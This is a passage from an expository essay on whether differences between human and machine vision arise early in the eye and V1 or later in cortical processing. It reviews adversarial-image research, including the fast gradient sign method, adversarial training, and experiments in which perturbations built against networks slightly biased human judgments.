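# Whether differences between human and machine vision are peripheral or central in origin

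## What peripheral and central explanations claim

People and image-recognition networks often respond differently to the same picture, and researchers disagree about where these differences begin. A peripheral explanation traces a difference to the eye or the early visual system, up to and including the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. A central explanation traces it to something later: how the brain represents objects, what it has learned to look for, the feedback between its areas, or the final decision. "Peripheral" here refers to a stage of processing, not to peripheral vision, which covers the part of the scene away from the point of gaze.

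The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved the pixel values up or down by .007, in a pattern computed from the network itself, and GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees the same panda in both pictures, so the two systems differ somewhere between the image file and the label.

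For the panda image, human and machine vision may receive different inputs before light reaches the eye. Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the panda perturbation is too small to survive saving in such a file. The psychologist Chaz Firestone similarly notes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that some perturbations are too small to change a single bit on an 8-bit display, so they are absent from the image the viewer sees. We can therefore learn little about the mind from a person's failure to notice them.

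But other perturbations are easy to see, so the screen cannot explain why they fool networks and not people. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits, allowing changes of .25 to pixel values that ran from 0 to 1. One of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered digits, which people read without difficulty.

### From the eye to a name

The cornea and lens slightly blur the light that reaches the retina, where the cones (the receptors for daylight and colour) sample it. Cones are most densely packed at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of gaze. Wang, Bensaid and colleagues (2019), in *Human foveal cone photoreceptor topography and its dependence on eye length*, imaged 28 living eyes and found peak densities between about 12,000 and 19,000 cones per square degree of visual angle. (A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.) This spacing limits how fine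 a pattern the cones can register faithfully. Vision scientists measure fineness as spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles per degree, and for a regular hexagonal array of that density the limit is roughly 59 to 74 cycles per degree.

Cone density falls steeply away from the fovea. Wang and colleagues measured a peak of 204,020 cones per square millimetre in one eye, while the review *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina* gives a low of about 2,000 in the outer retina, about a hundredth of that peak. *Modeling visual performance differences 'around' the visual field* reports that between about 2 and 7 degrees from the fovea, density is also about 30% greater along the horizontal than along the vertical. So a person who stares at the middle of a photograph receives fine detail only from the centre, and has to move their eyes to get it from the rest.

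The signal goes from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, and then to V1 at the back of the brain. V1 is the first area in the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. The signal then passes through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reports that each area begins to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and that activity specific to an image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after the image reaches the eye.

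The information changes form along the way. The retina and thalamus help to even out brightness and contrast, but each of their cells responds to little more than a point of the image, so identifying an object from their output is nearly as hard as identifying it from raw pixels. V1 responds to features such as the orientation of a bar, and it spreads the signal over roughly thirty times as many output neurons as it has inputs. This makes objects easier to identify, but simulations with a V1-like stage still fall far short of human recognition. In IT, a weighted sum over a few hundred neurons is enough to tell which object is present despite moderate changes in position, size and background. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the decision as such a sum followed by a threshold.

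Signals also travel backwards. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, but researchers dispute what the feedback does for recognition. DiCarlo and colleagues take as their working hypothesis that rapid recognition, within about 200 milliseconds, is largely a one-way cascade. They also describe a rival view, in which V1 sends uncertain evidence of an edge to later areas, and those areas, which have more context, send back signals that change how V1 handles it. If the second view is right, feedback is an obvious place to look for the source of human resistance to misleading pixels.

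### From pixels to a label

An image classifier starts from a rectangular grid of numbers with the same resolution throughout. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in this research, each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the grid and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The same weights apply at every position. The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and so on, so units deeper in the network depend on larger patches of the image and more complicated combinations of its values. The last layer produces a score for each label in a fixed list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

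The list of possible labels often comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 categories, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". A network with that list has no "none of these" option. The standard design also has nothing like eye movements or feedback, and the signal passes through once, from pixels to label.

During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled pictures and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. Methods for making adversarial perturbations also use the loss, but they keep the weights fixed and adjust the picture.

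### Adversarial perturbations

Write x for an image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss. An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to the image that makes the loss large while staying within a limit ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The expression under "max" means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t, such as "gibbon", instead minimizes L(θ, x + δ, t) under the same limit. Some studies cap the total change across all pixels rather than the largest change to any one. The two kinds of ε cannot be compared with each other, and even values of the same kind can be compared only on a common pixel scale, since some studies measure brightness from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255.

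Goodfellow and colleagues produced the panda with a one-step shortcut, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss. The method moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

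Such small steps matter because their effects add up across inputs. Suppose a single unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so with ε at .007 the sum shifts by about 1,050m. To produce the same shift through one input of average weight, that input would have to change by 1,050 units, but a real input can vary by only a unit or two. Deep networks do more than compute a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

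The harm from an adversarial change depends much more on its direction than on its size. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the effects of its individual changes cancel out. Training a network on random noise also gives it little protection against adversarial changes. In a control experiment, a network trained on digits with random changes of ±ε still misread 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network without that training.

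An adversarial image is one that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues point out that, contrary to two common assumptions, the perturbation can be visible and people and machines need not disagree about the image. If the definition required disagreement, no image could be adversarial for a person, which would rule out the most direct test of a peripheral explanation. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that people give the unaltered image as the true one, and keep the perturbation small enough that it should not change what the picture shows.

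Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network, including its weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on some networks and tries it on another system. Every attack on a person is a transfer attack, because nobody has the weights of a human brain.

Networks can learn to resist. In adversarial training, the network trains on perturbed images with their correct labels, and the perturbations are continually recomputed against its current weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method on a somewhat larger network, its error on adversarial digits fell to 17.9%. Networks trained against one-step attacks remained vulnerable to attacks with many steps, however, as the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) recounts. The version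 that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the whole procedure as one problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part of the training problem uses a many-step attack to find the worst perturbation for each image, and the outer part finds weights that keep the average worst-case loss low. Against the strongest white-box attacks tested, the trained networks were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Against transfer attacks, they were above 95% and 64% accurate.

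Adversarial training changes what a network has learned but not its input, so it can make the network much harder to fool without reducing its acuity. This is a reason not to assume that human resistance to being fooled must come from the limits of the eye.

### Competence and performance

Firestone draws on developmental psychology and linguistics to compare human and machine vision, using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, the internal rules and states behind an ability. Performance is what it does when tested, under whatever limits the test imposes. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. By contrast, someone who has only ever learned English cannot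 follow Mandarin because that person does not know the language.

Behaviour alone does not show whether a failure is peripheral or central. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, they stared longer at an object that floated unsupported than at one that rested on a surface, because they had expected the floating object to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Removing the peripheral obstacle made the infants look more like adults, but it left the chimpanzee as different from humans as before, which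 made a real gap in his competence much more likely.

Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines, and offers three rules:

1. Limit machines like humans, for instance by blurring a network's input the way the eye does.
2. Limit humans like machines, for instance by making people choose from the network's own list of labels.
3. Align the task, even if this means different materials for each system. Psychologists who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, because a dollar means nothing to a rat.

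If a difference remains after all this, Firestone thinks it is probably deep. His example is the trouble some networks have judging whether two shapes are the same.

The first rule bears on adversarial images. Elsayed and colleagues designed perturbations to fool networks that received images through a model of the retina. The perturbed images also swayed people who saw them briefly. Firestone interprets this as a case where "placing a superficial limitation on a peripheral processing stage attenuated a difference" that others had attributed to more central processes. He adds that this need not explain all human resistance to such attacks.

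The inference is reasonable, but it conflates the distinction between superficial and deep with the distinction between peripheral and central. A fixed list of labels is a superficial limit, yet it sits at the very end of the network, far from the input. Working memory also limits performance, and it is nowhere near the eye. Showing that a difference is one of performance therefore does not show that it arises early. That also requires showing that the limit is an early one and that removing or imposing it is what changes the result.

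### Where the early stages end

Firestone sometimes draws the line between peripheral and central straight after the eye. Information processing, he writes, is surely the business of "the mind, not the eye". But his examples of humanlike limits on machines include a network with a simulated V1, and V1 is part of the cortex. In *How Do We Look?*, the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini describes the early visual system as running from the retina through the thalamus to V1. An older usage puts the line within V1. *Binocular rivalry* (1978), a review of research on what happens when each eye receives a different picture, calls processes central if they follow the analysis of both eyes' images, and signals from the two eyes first converge on single neurons in V1.

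Where the line between peripheral and central is drawn changes how some results are interpreted. If a simulated V1 makes a network harder to fool, the result favours a peripheral explanation when the line is drawn after V1, but a central one when it is drawn after the eye, because the benefit comes from something the cortex does. Under either definition, evidence that blur in the eye removes a perturbation counts as peripheral, and evidence about IT counts as central.

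The wider definition, which counts V1 as peripheral, matches how neuroscientists usually speak of early vision, but it fits less well with Firestone's idea of a limit that hides what a system can do. Blur and coarse sampling fit that idea because they discard information. V1 mostly re-encodes information, which is odd to call a superficial constraint. V1 also receives feedback from later areas, so a response there is safely "early" only if it occurs before that feedback can arrive.

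### What each explanation predicts

If the cause is peripheral, the difference should shrink when the machine receives the same degraded input as the person. The simplest test puts a front end, a fixed first stage that imitates the retina, the thalamus or V1, before an ordinary network. If a perturbation computed without the front end stops working once the front end is in place, that perturbation did not get through the early stages. An attacker who knows about the front end can compute a new perturbation that does get through. If the peripheral explanation is right, this new perturbation should affect people too, which is a riskier prediction.

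A peripheral explanation also implies that the perturbation is weak or absent in early neural responses, so recordings from V1 should look nearly the same for the clean and altered images. If people resist the perturbation only because early vision doesn't pick it up, they should make the machine's mistakes once it is made visible.

There is already some evidence against that last prediction. Elsayed and colleagues report that people find no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even when it is magnified. Goodfellow and colleagues changed handwritten digits by as much as a quarter of the pixel range, and people still read them correctly. But each perturbation was generated using a single network. Perturbations designed to fool many networks, or one network from many viewpoints, sometimes contain features that people see as resembling the wrongly labeled class, so the prediction may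 be more accurate for stronger attacks.

A central explanation predicts that the signal reaches the cortex and is discounted there. Early responses to the clean and altered images should differ, while later responses, or at least the person's choice, should stay the same. If the discounting depends on feedback, people should be easier to fool when they see a picture too briefly for feedback to have much effect. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that even this result would have two interpretations. People with unlimited time might be more robust, or they might be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations that nobody can compute from a network without feedback.

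Another possible central explanation is that the perturbation targets features the brain never learned to use, so the brain has nothing to discount. Transfer between networks shows how easily this could happen. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbations on their adversarially trained network and applied them to a network without that training, the second network misclassified 40.9% of the images, less than half its 89.4% error rate under a direct attack. Both networks received identical pixels, with no eye to filter them. An attack can thus lose much of its effect simply because it was built for another system, which may explain some of the human advantage.

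The two explanations can both be true. Firestone suggests that a network with humanlike acuity during training could barely represent the finest detail in its training images, and so might come to depend on it less. If human eyes have a similar effect over years of seeing, then a peripheral limit causes a lasting central difference in what the later stages have learned. Testing for this effect requires blurring the images while the network learns, because blurring the input to a trained network would miss it.

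## Adversarial images made to pass through a model of the eye

Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations through a model of the eye, but never showed people a matching set made without it. Firestone's peripheral interpretation of their experiment depends on that comparison. In a later study, much the same group found that the model was not essential.

### How the attack worked

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet classifiers at once. Each network received its input through a "retinal layer", which blurs a picture more strongly further from the centre of gaze. Five of the networks had trained with this layer in place, and the researchers added it to the other five after training.

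The layer estimates how much detail the eye can resolve at each point on the screen. For a point at distance s from the centre of the image, and a viewer at distance D from the screen:

$$\varphi = \tan^{-1}(s/D), \qquad r = \min(\alpha\varphi,\ \beta)$$

Here φ is the angle between the point and the centre of gaze, and r is the smallest angle between two dots that the eye can tell apart at that point. The constant α sets how fast resolution worsens away from the centre, and β caps the loss. The resolution estimates come from macaques. The layer converts r into a cutoff f, the spatial frequency at which one cycle spans 2r, and multiplies the contrast of a pattern with spatial frequency G by exp(−G²/f²). A pattern at the cutoff keeps 37% of its contrast, and one twice as fine keeps about 2%. Because the calculation is differentiable, an attack can compute gradients through the layer and favour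 changes that survive it.

The researchers chose three pairs of familiar categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph so that the networks would classify it as the other category in its pair. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit high enough for people to notice the change on a screen. They kept an altered photograph only if it fooled all ten networks, since alterations that fool many networks tend to fool new ones too.

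The altered images caused errors in two networks outside the original ten. A ResNet V2 50 assigned 87% of the altered pets, 85% of the spiders and snakes, and 57% of the vegetables to the wrong member of the pair. An adversarially trained Inception V3 misclassified 89%, 87% and 74%, respectively. Both networks had correctly classified at least 96% of the clean photographs in every pair.

### A brief look

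Thirty-eight people sat 61 centimetres from a screen and looked at a cross in its centre. An image 14.2 degrees wide then appeared there for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called a mask, interfere with further processing of the image. The participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

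Elsayed and colleagues kept the exposure short for two reasons. People given plenty of time name such objects almost perfectly, so a small effect on their perception would not show up as errors. A short exposure also leaves less time for feedback between brain areas.

Any pattern added to a photograph might cause errors by cluttering it, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It fooled the two unseen networks at most 1.5% of the time.

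People made more errors on the adversarial images than on the clean or the flipped ones. The difference from the flipped images was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the average difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The paper presents the experiment as the first of five, but the data come from the same 38 people, so this is not a replication. On the same comparison, the unseen networks lost 72 to 89 points of accuracy, far more than people did, even though the people were hurried.

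People could have made more errors simply because the perturbation hid part of the animal. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues included trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, someone might see an aeroplane, altered towards "dog" by up to 40 levels, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only added clutter, people would choose its target half the time. They chose it more than half the time in all three pairs, most often for spiders and snakes and least often for vegetables. They also answered faster in the pairs with the stronger bias, which suggests greater confidence.

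A conference reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper objected that the bias might arise because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That resemblance alone would not produce a preference for the target, because the researchers aimed equal numbers of perturbations at each class. But they kept only the images that fooled at least seven of the ten networks, and a picture that already looks faintly doglike is probably easier to push towards "dog". The images they kept may therefore have resembled their targets before they were altered. The test did not include the unaltered versions for comparison.

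### Choosing between two altered pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues were also concerned about the 2018 study's limit of 32 levels, which is larger than attacks on networks usually need. Perturbations of that size might hide the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. They repeated the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. People still made more errors on the adversarial images, 13.5% against 8.9%, and the researchers accept that hidden features may account for some of the original effect.

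Their main experiments avoid the problem with smaller perturbations and a different question. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not guide the choice. The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

| The two versions of one photograph | Example of the question | People | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) |
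|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more catlike to the networks, and the same cat made less so | Which looks more like a cat? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| An object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| An object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? (or a truck, in other blocks) | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

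In the first pairing, a perturbation might make a cat look more catlike just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might choose the more distorted image, although a control experiment indicated that they did not. The third pairing is the most convincing, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed. It also removes the worry about preselected images, since both versions start from one photograph. Its drawback is that the question can be silly, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

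The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was already detectable at 2 levels. At that size, people who saw the third pairing made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, while an unseen network did so on 85.3%. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in a summary of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

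Inattention explains some of the gap, since it moves people's choices towards 50%, but it cannot explain much. If people matched the network whenever they paid attention and guessed otherwise, a rate of 52% would mean that they paid attention on only about 6% of trials. Yet the researchers included trials with an obvious answer and removed anyone who failed two of them.

Veerabadran and colleagues offer four more substantial reasons for the gap, all of them central: people learn from richer experience, use vision for more than classification, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have feedback connections.

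A fifth experiment tested whether convolutional or self-attention networks produce perturbations that affect people more. Distant parts of a picture can influence one another directly in a self-attention network, but not in a convolutional one. The researchers trained both kinds of network on the same data, to almost equal accuracy. When they ran the third pairing with each kind separately, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time for convolutional perturbations and 52.5% for self-attention ones, a difference too small to be reliable (p = 0.062). They then compared the two kinds of perturbation directly, using the same photograph, target and limit of 16 levels. People judged the self-attention version to be more like the target more often, by 10 to 13 points.

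The self-attention perturbations had more structure along edges, and the edge difference within a pair weakly predicted which picture people chose (a correlation of 0.16). The self-attention network also relied slightly more on shape, with a shape bias of 46.9% against 41.7%. Both perturbations had to pass through the same human eyes, so the difference may lie in learned features and therefore be central. But it could also be peripheral, because a perturbation that follows edges might contain less of the fine detail that eyes lose. Luminance and contrast were similar in the two sets of images, but their spatial frequencies might still have differed.

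### What the retinal layer contributes

These experiments support a peripheral explanation only if the retinal layer resembles the eye in the ways that matter and is the reason the images affect people.

The layer imitates the eye's loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze, but not its uneven sensitivity to colour or to change over time. The formula gives no blur at the exact centre, where φ is zero. The layer also weakens detail without adding noise. A network computes with nearly exact numbers, so it might still use a pattern at 2% of its original contrast that noisy neurons could easily miss.

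The pictures were 256 pixels wide and covered 14.2 degrees, or about 18 pixels per degree. The finest pattern they could contain had about 9 cycles per degree, far below the 59 to 74 that foveal cones can register. Cone spacing therefore cannot remove the perturbation at the centre of gaze, though its contrast could still be too low for people to see, and resolution matters more towards the edges.

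It is harder to establish whether the layer causes the effect. Elsayed and colleagues showed how removing the layer changed the perturbation on one example image, but they did not compare how people responded to the two versions. They noticed that many of their images had weakened or strengthened edges, often through changes at medium spatial frequencies, which would survive blurring. But those changes could equally come from attacking ten networks at once. In another of their examples, a cat altered towards "dog" looked more doglike to people as the number of attacked networks rose from one to ten.

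Veerabadran and colleagues used the retinal layer in their first four experiments. They write in their methods section that it "was not essential" and that they could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it, but they give no figures there for the comparison. They describe no retinal layer for the networks in the fifth experiment, and the perturbations made with those networks also biased people.

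This counts against the peripheral explanation, but less than it might seem. The layer is designed for a person at a known distance who looks at the centre of the image. In the online experiments, people sat wherever they liked and moved their eyes freely between two pictures. Because of this uncertainty, the researchers also designed perturbations to keep working when a picture was rotated, shifted or shrunk to as little as half its width. Shrinking a picture removes its finest detail, so this requirement may have had much of the same effect as the layer. If the comparison used these perturbations, it is weak evidence about whether the layer helped in 2018, when people kept their eyes on a central cross.

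Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects without describing any model of the eye. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, they attacked ResNet50 networks and showed people the resulting images for 200 milliseconds with no mask, asking them to choose among nine animal categories. When the attacked network had undergone adversarial training, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had little effect. The study limited the Euclidean (L2) norm of each perturbation to 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, that is a change of about 20 levels per value on the 0-to-255 scale.

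The same attack could also steer people toward a particular wrong answer. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed a perturbation at one animal, people picked that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. So with the same network architecture and the same human eyes, a change in how the network is trained can turn a perturbation that people ignore into one that changes what they report.

This shows that an attack can have a large effect on people even when the model used to make it has no retinal front end. The eye may still matter, because an adversarially trained network may come to rely on coarser patterns, which also pass through the eye more easily.

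The most direct problem for an explanation based on acuity is that people can see a change of 32 levels. With unlimited time, they still named 86.5% of the altered cats and dogs correctly, while the two unseen networks in the 2018 study named 8.7% and 6.0% of altered pets correctly. People with unlimited time can also point the fovea at any part of the picture, so they can see the perturbation better than people who view it for 63 milliseconds. If limited acuity protected people from the perturbation, looking longer should make them easier to fool.

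Even a 2-level perturbation gets past the eye to some extent, since the 52% result shows that it biased people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study by Han and colleagues (2019), in which early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. The eye may still weaken a 2-level perturbation a great deal, but this cannot be the whole reason that people resist a 32-level one.

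### Feedback and the effect of time

In slides for a September 2018 talk, Elsayed and colleagues reported that the effect on people mostly vanishes with longer viewing. In their example, four out of six people mistook a spider for a snake after a brief look. None of the 13 people who answered a later email survey, with time to study the picture, made the same mistake. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that extra time allows feedback and higher-level thinking to correct the first impression.

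This is a plausible central explanation, but one picture is weak evidence for it, especially one chosen because it worked. The 2018 paper also includes a picture of a cat, altered towards "dog", that has a strong effect even on people who look at it for a long time.

The mask probably did not block all feedback. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, a 2014 review, describes recordings in which masks left V1's early response largely unchanged but suppressed its activity after about 100 milliseconds, which fits the idea that masks interrupt feedback. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* describes an experiment by Boehler and colleagues in which rapid feedback changed V1's activity between 100 and 120 milliseconds after a picture appeared. This change began about 27 milliseconds after V1's first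 response, which puts that response at about 73 milliseconds. A mask that starts 63 milliseconds after the picture should therefore reach V1 at about 136 milliseconds, after the rapid feedback has arrived.

Researchers also disagree about what a mask does. *Beyond core object recognition* sets out three possibilities: fast signals from the mask catch up with slower signals from the picture, the mask interrupts feedback, or neurons that respond to the mask inhibit those that respond to the picture. In *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking*, Silverstein (2015) simulated masking and found that inhibition on the way forward and interrupted feedback may both contribute. According to *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, forward and feedback activity overlap in time and place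 soon after the first forward sweep, which makes them hard to separate by any method.

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports that masks lowered people's accuracy on hard-to-recognize pictures but had no significant effect on easy ones. Either feedback that helps mainly with difficult pictures or a mask that only weakened the first response would produce this pattern.

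Brief viewing may matter for a simpler reason. When people have less time to see an object, they have weaker evidence about what it is, so a small shift in that evidence changes more of their answers. Suppose the perturbation always shifts the evidence toward the wrong answer by a quarter of a standard deviation. Accuracy would fall by about 9 percentage points if people would otherwise be 75% correct, but by only about 1 point if they would otherwise be 99% correct. The perturbation has the same effect on perception in both cases, so this account doesn't require feedback to remove that effect during longer viewing.

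The unlimited-time results fit this account well. In the paired choices, the perturbations still influenced people when they had no time limit. Feedback therefore does not erase the signal, although it may help stop the signal from changing what people call the object. In the untimed cat-and-dog test, the difference in errors was 4.6 points, within the range estimated for brief viewing. I would not rely heavily on that comparison, because the people and settings differed and covered features may explain part of the difference in errors.

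Stronger attacks also remain effective when people look for longer. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, by Gaziv and colleagues, reports exposures from 17 to 800 milliseconds, with the total change limited to 20. The share of answers that did not match the original animal stayed largely stable across that range. This is not a clean test of feedback, because no mask was used and feedback could continue after even the shortest exposure.

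Some of these images may no longer show the original object. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked an adversarially trained network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. They estimate from a small study with people that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the altered images. Someone who gives such an image a new name is not making a mistake, so feedback has nothing to correct.

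Ordinary photographs offer a further test. If feedback were the main reason that people and networks make different errors, people should err more like networks when they have less time. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, published in 2026, compared people with ten networks and found no such convergence at shorter exposures. After only 17 milliseconds, people already agreed with one another about which natural images were difficult. "Early" in the title refers to time, and a difference that arises in the first sweep of processing could come from V1 or from IT cortex. The result therefore weakens the feedback explanation without favouring a peripheral one.

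### An experiment to isolate the layer

A direct test would use one set of trained networks and one set of photographs, and compute each perturbation twice, with the retinal layer and without it. The networks' weights must be the same both times. If one version came from networks trained with blur and the other from networks trained without it, the networks would also differ in what they had learned, and the comparison would include a central difference as well as a peripheral one.

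People would then see the images one at a time while an eye tracker confirmed that they were looking at the centre. The trials with two wrong answers would work for this test, provided that every photograph appears with both kinds of perturbation, aimed at each target in turn. The test would need a large group or many trials per person, because the difference may be small. In the fifth experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, about 380 people were not enough to establish a one-point difference between two kinds of perturbation.

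The experiment would also need a third set of perturbations, made with a reversed layer that blurs the centre of the picture and leaves the edges sharp. This is because any blur might push an attack towards coarser patterns, which affect people more, but only a layer that matches the eye should put those patterns where a person looking at the centre can see them. The researchers would have to check that all three sets equally often fool networks that were not used to make them, because adding a layer can also change the strength of an attack.

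Another of the 2018 reviewers suggested varying the exposure, which would separate the layer's effect from the effect of time. If the advantage comes from matching the eye, it should persist at longer exposures while people hold their gaze steady, at least until they make too few errors naming the objects for it to be measured. It should shrink once they can move their eyes, because the layer no longer describes what they can see.

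## Networks given a simulated retina or primary visual cortex

Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the retina in front of their networks so that the resulting perturbations would affect people. Other researchers have tested whether an early stage of vision makes a network harder to fool. They add a front end that imitates the retina, the thalamus or V1, keep the rest of the network, retrain it on ordinary labelled photographs and attack it again.

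If the new network resists an attack that defeats the old one, the added stage is responsible, but it might help in two ways. It may weaken the perturbation before it reaches the later layers. It may also hide some features throughout training, so that the later layers learn to depend on other features. Most of these studies keep the added stage in place during both training and testing, so they measure the two effects together.

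The attack must also account for the front end. A white-box attack does this by following the gradient back through the front end to the pixels. A perturbation computed without the front end is only a transfer attack, which may fail for reasons unrelated to the eye. Adversarial training provides a second comparison because it involves no model of early vision.

### Crops and uneven sampling

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tried an early and very simple version in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. Their "foveation" cropped the picture to one region and resized it to fill the network's usual input. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had the right label among its top five guesses for 78.4% of clean pictures and 0.5% of adversarial ones. Cropping each adversarial picture to the object, using a box that a person had drawn, raised this to 78.0%. Two other networks recovered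 to about 83%. Crops chosen by a model of where people look worked nearly as well.

Luo and colleagues explain this by treating the network as roughly linear for small changes to the picture. If w stands for the network's effective weights, T for the crop and δ for the perturbation, then

$$f(T(x+\delta)) \approx w\cdot T(x) + w\cdot T(\delta)$$

Training teaches a network to recognize objects at many positions and sizes, so the crop hardly changes the first term. But training doesn't teach the network to respond the same way to a perturbation that has been moved and enlarged, so the second term shrinks. The researchers had also used the smallest perturbations that would cause an error, so even a slight weakening could make them fail. After the crop, a perturbation had to be five to eight times larger to cause an error.

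When Luo and colleagues computed perturbations for the cropped picture itself, accuracy fell to 2–3%. Shifting the crop slightly then raised it to 77–83%. The protection therefore came from changing the crop after the attacker had computed the perturbation. People do something similar when they move their eyes, but an attacker can plan for movement too. Researchers have made adversarial objects that fool networks from many angles and in different lighting.

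*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) describes two networks modelled more closely on anatomy. The "retinal" network received an image resampled densely around a fixation point and sparsely elsewhere, as cones sample a scene. The "cortical" network imitated the range of receptive field sizes in V1. It took four square crops around the fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resized them all to 40 pixels wide, and processed each in a separate branch. Both networks averaged their scores over five fixation points.

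The researchers attacked the networks mainly with projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step method, and computed the gradients through the resampling. Most of the tests used ten ImageNet classes. Both designs were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than the better of two ordinary networks when no pixel changed by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 levels out of 255. The advantage mostly disappeared with larger perturbations. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, both designs did better than ordinary networks and worse than an adversarially trained one. At a limit of 0.05, about 13 levels, every network without adversarial training had close to 0% accuracy.

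Losing pixels did not by itself produce the gain in robustness. When Reddy and colleagues shrank the pictures evenly and enlarged them again, robustness dropped below that of the ordinary networks, and an even blur helped only a little. They suspect that uneven sampling encourages a network to learn larger features, which are harder to disturb. If so, the simulated retina protects the network indirectly, by changing what it learns. Uneven sampling did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures. On the full ImageNet set, the retinal network named 62.9% of them correctly, compared with 61.3% for the better of the ordinary networks and 56.3% for the cortical network.

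### Attacks that fail because the gradient is spoiled

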